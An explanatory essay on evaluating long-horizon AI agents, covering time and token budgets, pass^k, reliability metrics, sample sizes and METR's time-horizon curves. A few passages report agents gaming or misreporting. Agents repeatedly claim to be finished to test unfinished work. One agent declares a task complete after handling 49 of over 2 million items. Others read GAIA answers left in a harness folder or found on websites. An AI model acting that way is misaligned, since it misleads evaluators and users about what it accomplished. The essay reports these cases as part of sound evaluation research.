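The longer limit doesn't explain the whole rise in scores since the first version. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 of the 46 original tasks with a 90-minute limit and 14 of 47 almost identical tasks with a three-hour limit. But in version 2.0, the harness also checks the work whenever an agent says it is finished, and makes the agent continue if the work fails. Agents can therefore test a solution by claiming to be finished, which would have ended the run in the first version. They did this often, with GPT-6 Astra averaging 24 claims in each run it didn't pass. Of all such claims by agents, 92% came from runs that never passed.

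Under this rule, an agent can no longer end a run by wrongly declaring success, so nearly every failed run will continue until the limit. A high share of timeouts in version 2.0 is therefore largely a result of how the harness works.

Li and colleagues estimate that the third hour accounted for 51% of the spending but only 21% of the passes, mainly because each step resends a longer history. A pass in the third hour cost about eight times as much as one in the first. That ratio is an upper bound, because the estimate leaves out providers' discounts for repeated text.

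### Experiments with longer time limits

On Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limits to as much as 32 times their original values. At the original limits, more than half of the failed trials had ended in timeouts. The extra time nearly eliminated timeouts for most models, except some small ones. Many tasks still went unsolved, so although time was an obstacle on some tasks, most of the remaining failures had another cause.

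The longer limits also closed most of the gap between two harnesses. With the original limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus 2. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5 when both harnesses had more time. Terminus 2 had mostly slowed the models down, but a leaderboard with a fixed limit made them look less capable.

Benchmark designers can choose limits by experiment. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers first ran the tasks with far more time and computing power than they expected agents to need. They then reduced both to levels that didn't affect the scores, including an eight-hour limit for every task. Leading models now rarely or never time out, though Claude Sonnet 5 still did occasionally. It used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

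RE-Bench, which compares agents with people on research-engineering tasks, also has a maximum time limit of eight hours. Wang and colleagues note that it fixes the wall-clock time in advance. This gives a person and an agent the same deadline, but the agent may take many more actions before it.

### Experiments with larger token budgets

At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested larger token budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. The model could submit answers repeatedly in both conditions, but it learned whether each answer was correct in only one of them. When a history grew too long, the harness replaced the older parts with a summary.

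The table shows the average gain from raising the largest commonly used budget to the one in the experiment. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain per tenfold increase, assuming each doubling adds the same number of points.

| Benchmark | Token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
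| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets above the usual levels would do little to improve scores on the two software benchmarks. I think this is misleading for Terminal-Bench, where the gain was small mainly because the budget grew by only 37%. Relative to the increase in budget, Terminal-Bench scores rose almost as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving when they reached the 10-million-token limit. These rates are rough estimates, since the budget range tested on Terminal-Bench was short, the gains varied a lot between models, and the experiment used only 12 FrontierMath problems.

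AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a larger effect from a lower starting point. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On its security tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size takes about twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

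A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If every task gets the same budget, agents can look as if they break down on long tasks when they have only run out of tokens. On AISI's shorter security tasks, the leading models could complete tasks of roughly 2 hours 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks of roughly 14 hours at the same rate.

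### When a larger budget doesn't help

Raising the token limit helps only if the agent can use the extra tokens. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had hit the limit, letting them continue past it. On the task of recognizing AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 47 of all 60 runs still did worse than the same model answering the items one at a time, compared with 48 before. The other 39 runs had never hit the limit. In one of these, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mistook the first 49 lines of a file for the whole file, labeled 49 of more than 2 million items and declared the task complete with 99% of its tokens unused.

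Extra time can make a result worse. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had to estimate redshifts, which astronomers use to measure how far away galaxies are. The score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. When agents received only the basic task, the mean score fell from −0.43 with a short time budget to −0.71 with a long one. When they also received a description of the required interface, the mean rose from −0.61 to −0.38. Agents without the description probably spent the extra time pursuing a wrong approach.

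*Beyond Success Rate* found a similar contrast between two security benchmarks. On Cybench, where agents break into systems, success rose with spending. On BOTS v1, where they investigate attacks by searching logs, agents often spent more on searches after they had missed the important clue.

A high share of timeouts is weak evidence that a larger budget would help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Most successes in that study took fewer than 2.5 million tokens, but they came mainly from an easier benchmark, so we can infer little from them about how many tokens the failed tasks would have needed.

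### Memory and processors

An agent that compiles programs or trains models also needs memory and processors, so its budget includes limits on these too. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. In the strictest setting, the system shut down any container that exceeded the memory recommended for its task, even for a moment. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs in that setting, compared with 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than in the strictest setting.

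Most of that gain came from agents using methods that had been impossible with less memory, rather than from preventing crashes. Raising the memory allowance to three times the recommended level cut errors to 2.1% but made no clear difference to the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of software packages, which uses up a small allowance before they have written any code. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves and succeed with a small or large allowance.

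The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless they know the models ran with the same resources.

### Reading one model's result

Hy4, a model from Tencent, passed 15 of the 77 tasks (19.5%) in version 2.0 of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and tied for fourth place. Several of the benchmark's developers work at Tencent. Hy4 was the slowest model, at 141 seconds per step, compared with 23 for MiniMax M3. At that speed, it could take about 77 steps in three hours.

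Hy4's median pass took 58 steps, compared with 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5.6 Sol passed more tasks and some of those may have been harder. But Hy4's median pass also took 121 minutes. With a one-hour limit, it would have had time for about 25 steps and would have finished ninth. A limit of 80 steps would have affected Hy4 very little, but MiniMax M3, whose median pass took 218 steps, would have lost more than half of its passes. A spending limit would also have favored Hy4, which cost $3.71 per task. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on the tasks it passed and far more on the ones it didn't.

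Slow servers can explain only part of Hy4's pace. On average, it made 79 calls to the model per task and waited a total of 103 minutes for the answers, or about 78 seconds per call. The other 63 seconds or so of each step went mostly to running commands. If the model had answered twice as fast, Hy4 would have had time for roughly 106 steps instead of 77. The model also spent some of the waiting time reasoning, which a faster server would shorten but not remove.

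Of the 62 tasks that Hy4 didn't pass, no model passed 24. At least one other model passed each of the remaining 38 within three hours, so those are the best candidates for a longer run. If Hy4 passed all 38 with more time, its completion rate would rise from 19.5% to 69%. Its half-hourly scores on these tasks would show where it was still gaining when time ran out, and rerunning them with an eight-hour limit would show how many it can finish. The 19.5% rate is for runs of about 77 steps with a three-hour limit, in a harness that makes Hy4 continue whenever it wrongly declares a task finished.

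## Repeating runs to separate ability from consistency

Hy4 passed 15 of the 77 tasks, but it attempted each one only once. It may be able to do those 15 every time and the other 62 never, or it may have about a one-in-five chance on every task and would pass a different set next time. Researchers have to run the same tasks again to find out which is closer to the truth.

### Pass@k and pass^k

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers average both over a benchmark's tasks. With one attempt, both equal the ordinary completion rate. For example, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports both for three attempts at everyday tasks.

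Pass@k suits work where a test can identify a successful attempt, such as writing a function that has to pass a set of checks. When every attempt has to succeed, as in handling the same request from many customers, pass^k is the better measure.

Suppose an agent has a completion rate of 50%. Its results over four attempts depend on how its successes are spread over the tasks:

| Spread of successes | pass^4 | pass@4 |
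|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds half the time | 6% | 94% |
| A third always succeed, a third never do, a third succeed half the time | 35% | 65% |
| Half always succeed, half never do | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, the tasks that always succeed contribute 33% to pass^4. The uncertain tasks, which make up a third of the total, add only 2% because each has a 1-in-16 chance of succeeding in all four runs.

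Pass^4 applies to four attempts at the same task. If a user gives the agent four different tasks chosen at random from a large pool, it completes all four about 6% of the time in every row. But in the last row, the user can learn which tasks the agent handles and give it only those.

To estimate these measures, researchers run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. The formulas use C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

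pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent completes a task in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^4 is 21%. The estimated pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include at least one success.

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, which would give 32% here, overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, this method gives an average of 17% with four runs, while the correct value is 6%.

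### GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. This split is close to the middle row of the table.

Under the basic model of compounding errors, every minute of work carries the same risk of failure on every task. If that were true, GPT-5 would succeed about 63% of the time on a 90-minute task and 40% of the time on a 3-hour one. METR normally runs each task six times. With success rates in that range, at most about 7% of tasks would have the same result in all six runs. But in METR's data, about two thirds of the tasks had the same result every time.

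So GPT-5's success depended more on the task than on luck. Errors may still compound within a task. Over 100 steps, 99.9% per-step accuracy gives a 90% chance of success, while 95% gives 0.6%, so a model can seem to always finish one task and never finish another of the same length if the second has harder steps. METR's result does rule out the model having the same per-step accuracy on every task.

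Six runs can't prove that an agent always succeeds at a task, though. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would succeed in all six 53% of the time, so the agent probably fails some of the tasks in the "always" group occasionally.

An agent that completes a task in some runs but not others has the necessary ability, so trying again can work if something can check the result and a failed attempt does no lasting damage. If the agent fails every time, more attempts will probably waste money. The agent may lack a skill or a piece of information, or the task itself may be faulty.

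### τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a customer-service benchmark of 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer, so the wording of the conversation changes from run to run while the request stays the same.

In one task, a customer wants to exchange two items from an order, but the shop's system accepts only one exchange request per order. GPT-4o submitted the first item by itself, so it could no longer exchange the second.

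GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task in all eight runs, was slightly under 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if the agent had a 61.2% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest. The agent was therefore dependable on some tasks, at most about a quarter, and erratic on many others.

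Repeated runs also helped Yao and colleagues find mistakes in their own benchmark. They ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each shop task and checked the tasks it rarely or never completed for ambiguous instructions.

### Reliability as four separate properties

A completion rate also leaves out other things that a user would want to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define four properties:

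- *Consistency* is high if repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, involve similar actions and cost about the same.
- *Robustness* is the share of its completion rate that an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability* is high if the agent's stated confidence in its work agrees with the results.
- *Safety* depends on how often the agent breaks rules, for example by refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

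The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

They tested 15 models on GAIA's 165 public questions and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, leaving out 24 with known errors. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where possible. Results still varied between runs, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are.

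*Outcome consistency* is the part of consistency closest to pass^k. For a task with an observed success rate of p, it is (2p − 1)². A task completed in all five runs scores 1, one completed in four scores 0.36, and one completed in three scores 0.04. A task that fails in all five runs also scores 1, because the score measures repeatability, not ability. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's results site, an earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results.

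The tracker's pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the completion rates and outcome consistency in the table below. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but these numbers fit three. No whole number of successes in 130 runs gives GPT-5.5's rate of 79.5%, while 62 successes in 78 runs do. With three runs per task, the two published figures are enough to work out roughly how the 26 tasks divided:

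| Model | Completion rate | Outcome consistency | Always succeeded | Mixed | Always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |

Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency is almost as high as GPT-5.2's, mainly because it reliably fails. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that large models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Reliable failure may also explain part of the pattern.

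The study's main conclusion is that two years of large accuracy gains brought only small gains in reliability. The table shows how much this depends on the definition of reliability. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, outcome consistency barely rose and the number of mixed tasks fell by only one. But the share of tasks the agent completed in all three runs rose from about half to about 70%. Someone who needs the agent to succeed every time would consider that a large improvement.

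Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, and they discuss the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that. Among imperfect agents, two with the same completion rate can still differ, because one may fail on the same tasks every run, tasks that a user can then avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

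The results on GAIA, from Princeton's *Benchmark* and Princeton's *Provider*, two other pages of the tracker, support the case for measuring consistency separately. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming five runs per task:

| Model | Completion rate | Outcome consistency | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 44% |

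GPT-5.5 leads the older Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10 points on single attempts but by only 6 when two attempts must both succeed. These models date from 2025 to mid-2026, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

An agent can get a high consistency score by cheating, since one that finds the answer key will succeed every time. Princeton researchers found that their harness had left the GAIA answers in a folder the agent could open, and that agents also looked up the answers on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers have since removed the answers from the folder and blocked common sites that host them.

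GPT-5.5 completed as many GAIA tasks when the researchers injected tool faults as it did without them, but 9% fewer when they reworded the questions. Many other models showed the same pattern. A rewording can lead an agent to run a different search, whereas a failed tool usually returns an error that the agent can respond to.

Predictability includes both calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures, and models can be good at one without the other. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always says it is 80% confident is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues test for this by comparing an agent's confidence in pairs of runs, one successful and one failed. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 was more confident in the successful run in 72% of pairs. For Gemini 3.5 Flash the figure was 52%, slightly above the 50% expected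 by chance.

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs. GPT-4o, an older model, identified the violations from the records, so this figure depends on how it classified them.

### How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

Even a correctly measured completion rate is partly luck. Grok 4.5 led the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench with 13 passes on 46 tasks, or 28.3%. The standard error of a completion rate p measured on n tasks is

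√(p(1−p)/n)

which is 6.6 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives an interval of 17% to 43%.

This interval treats the 46 tasks as a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks. Running the same 46 tasks again reduces the luck within each task, but it can't show how the agent would do on other tasks. If B is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, W is the average variance within a task, and each task is run r times, the standard error is

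√((B + W/r)/n)

The agent that always succeeds on a third of tasks, never on another third and half the time on the rest has an average completion rate of 50%. With one run on each of 46 tasks, the standard error of that estimate is 7.4 percentage points. Running each task five times lowers it to 6.3 points but takes 230 runs, while running 92 tasks once each lowers it to 5.2 points. For estimating an agent's average completion rate, adding new tasks is usually more useful than repeating runs.

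Telling two agents apart takes more tasks than most long-horizon benchmarks have. The table gives the number each agent must attempt for a test at the 95% confidence level to detect the difference 80% of the time, if the two agents' results are treated as separate samples:

| True completion rates | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | about 90 |
| 50% and 60% | about 380 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |

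Small differences on small benchmarks mean very little. On the 26 airline tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 82.1% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 79.5%, a difference of two successes in 78 runs.

Comparing agents task by task requires less data, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. Only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails count as evidence. On the same 46 tasks, Grok 4.5 passed 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7. If Grok 4.5 passed the same seven and six more, all six disagreements favor it. Two equally good agents would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. If the agents had only three passes in common, Grok 4.5 would lead by ten tasks to four, and equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so a benchmark should publish results for each task.

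Repeated runs are more useful in this kind of comparison because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. More of the remaining error then comes from chance differences between runs of the same task, and repeating runs reduces that error.

Very high reliability takes the most evidence to establish. An agent has to succeed 299 times in a row before a tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. METR doesn't report the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

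## Fitting success rates against task length

METR combines an agent's success rates on tasks of many lengths into one figure, the *50% time horizon*. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) defines it as the amount of human labor an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, counting only work that people couldn't divide among themselves. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works.

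### METR's procedure

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025. It has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. Professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
3. The agent attempts each task several times, normally six. A program marks each run as a pass or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
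4. METR fits an S-shaped *logistic curve* that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. METR finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

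Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of n related tasks a weight of 1/√n. Four variants of one problem then count as much as two unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit on many random samples of the families, tasks and runs.

### The formula and an example

The curve has the formula

s = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where s is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, s is 50%. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable.

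The steepness is easier to understand in terms of odds. The odds of success are (h/t)ᵝ, so if β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. Solving the formula for t gives the length at which an agent succeeds with any chosen probability s:

t = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in the first brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in METR's first study. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives its 50% horizon as 59 minutes and its 80% horizon as 15 minutes. The odds of success therefore rise fourfold, from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, when the task length falls about fourfold. This means β is about 1, and the chance of success on a task of t minutes is roughly 59/(59 + t). That formula gives 92% for a 5-minute task, 33% for a 2-hour task and 20% for a 4-hour task.

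### METR's results

On the original 170 tasks, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The 80% horizon was shorter but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 213 days compared with 212 for the 50% horizon. METR also tried a linear model, which fit the data much worse than an exponential one.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a set of 228 tasks. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Several models' horizons changed a lot. The table gives them in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

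| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, so growth looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new tasks and 165 on the old ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

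METR then found a mistake in its fitting software, which had included a term that made every curve slightly too shallow (Barry, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). Removing the term in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

By then, the tasks were nearly too short to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so METR has little data on where the strongest models begin to fail.

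METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks for this update. Citing The Information, Faisal puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, though the models still fell short of people on work that requires judgment.

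At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at seven months. In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of it exceeding 40 hours.

### How a few tasks can change a long horizon

An agent's failures on very easy tasks can raise its 50% horizon. This is because the logistic curve predicts that a strong agent will almost always succeed on short tasks, and the fitting method penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success carries ten times the penalty of one where it predicts 50%. A shallower curve reduces this penalty, so the failures flatten the fit. The flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and, when there are few long tasks to constrain the other end, crosses 50% at a longer one.

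Barry demonstrated this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed all tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

Including or excluding a few tasks can also change a model's horizon by hours. The instructions and solutions for about 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. When Barry left these tasks out, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by less than 10%. The drop came almost entirely from the five tasks of RE-Bench, the research-engineering benchmark, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR found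 no sign that the model had memorized them. The model may just be good at that type of work.

The way METR handles cheating can matter even more, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimate ranged from about 11 to 270 hours.

Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One of the simplest, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model, best predicted the results on tasks left out of the fit. It put Claude Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours, well inside METR's confidence interval, so the choice of curve matters less than the small number of long tasks.

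Kwa is equally cautious about estimates for individual models. METR's original time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Ord's half-life model

METR's curve shows how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but not why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, calls the logistic curve a convenient form, not a claim about how a model's reasoning breaks down.

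Ord proposed a curve that follows from a simple explanation. Suppose that each minute of human work in a task carries the same risk of fatal failure, whatever has happened so far. The hazard rate is then constant, and the chance of success is

s = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the pⁿ model with minutes of human work in place of steps. The 50% horizon becomes a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing an 8-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a 16-hour task and about a 6% chance of finishing a 32-hour one.

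Under this model, an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

Ord's model has one parameter where METR's has two. That parameter is the half-life, which is the 50% horizon and determines all the others. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which is close given the uncertainty. When Ord compared the two models' curves by eye for six agents, the half-life curve fit about as well as METR's.

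The constant-hazard model didn't fit the results of people who attempted the same tasks. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still succeeded more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord writes that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours, so the prediction should be 0.4%. The gap between this prediction and people's results is therefore much larger than he states.

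### Hamilton's analysis and falling hazard

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times that allows the hazard to rise or fall. It adds a parameter k to Ord's formula:

s = 0.5^((t/h)ᵏ)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with length, as it does for a machine that wears out, and if k is below 1, it falls. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), reports that Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. At 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

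The table compares three agents that all have a 50% horizon of 8 hours but follow different curves:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 92% | 82% | 89% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 13 min | 2 h |
| 99% horizon | 7 min | 25 s | 5 min |

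With a falling hazard, the agent does better on very long tasks than Ord's original model predicts, but worse on short ones. METR's logistic curve also implies a falling hazard when β is 1, which is why its figures for long tasks are close to the Weibull figures.

Ord changed his mind because Hamilton found that k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him because, as he points out, a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it includes.

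For people, k was about 0.37. If a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of 8 hours, these values give the person a 31% chance of finishing a 32-hour task and the agent 20%. On a 1-hour task, the agent does better, at 82% compared with 73%. Newer models had much longer horizons than older ones, but their values of k were no closer to the human value.

### What a falling hazard means

METR's data record only whether each run passed, not when in the run an agent failed. Hamilton inferred the hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones. The results may mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work, perhaps because an agent that gets through the first hour has understood the task, but they don't show this directly.

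The hazard can also appear to fall because some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, so its hazard is constant within every task. Its overall success rate is about 50% at 3 hours, 39% at 6 hours and 30% at 12 hours. A single constant hazard with the same success rate at 3 hours would give 25% at 6 hours and 6% at 12. The agent's success rate falls more slowly because it already fails most of the risky tasks at 3 hours, and most of its remaining successes are on the safer tasks, where extra length does little harm.

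Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first essay. It is likely, because GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others. The same explanation may apply to the human curve, which combines people of different skill.

A falling hazard across tasks is therefore compatible with the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, in which models became less accurate as a run went on. A time-horizon curve can't show whether agents deteriorate during long runs.

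### Why the data don't settle the 99% horizon

The choice of curve makes little difference near 50%, where METR has the most information. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Barry found that the two predict held-out tasks about equally well. But when both are fitted to METR's data, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he thinks the main lesson is that nobody knows the 99% horizon.

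The curve's steepness, β, matters as much as its type. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its β was about 0.6. METR's formula then gives a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds. With the same 50% horizon and a β of 1, the 99% horizon would be 7 minutes. But as Barry's experiment showed, β depends heavily on a few failures on easy tasks, which could come from faults in the tasks.

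Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. If even 2% of them were impossible, no agent could pass more than 98%, and every agent would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

The uncertainty affects forecasts. If all horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does under a constant hazard, and about 37 months after under a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6.

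METR's curve has only two parameters, so success on very long tasks can change the predicted success rate on shorter ones, and with it even the 80% horizon. Kwa notes that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent improved on tasks it completes 20% of the time. A more flexible curve would avoid this but would need more tasks.

### Human time and difficulty for an agent

The curves discussed so far are based on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for agents as their length increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

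Nguyen and Fithian used *item-response theory*, a method from educational testing. When many students take the same exam, the method uses their right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each student is. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Nguyen and Fithian then related each task's difficulty to how long it takes a human, using a *spline*, a curve made of joined sections, which can be steep in one place and flat in another.

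Tasks got harder for the models fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely changed. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Horizons in the flat range are also unstable, because a small change in success rates can change them greatly. Suppose an agent passes 49% of 2-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is just under 2 minutes. If a new version does 6 percentage points better at every task length, it passes 51% of the 30-minute tasks, and its horizon rises to over 30 minutes, more than 15 times as long as before.

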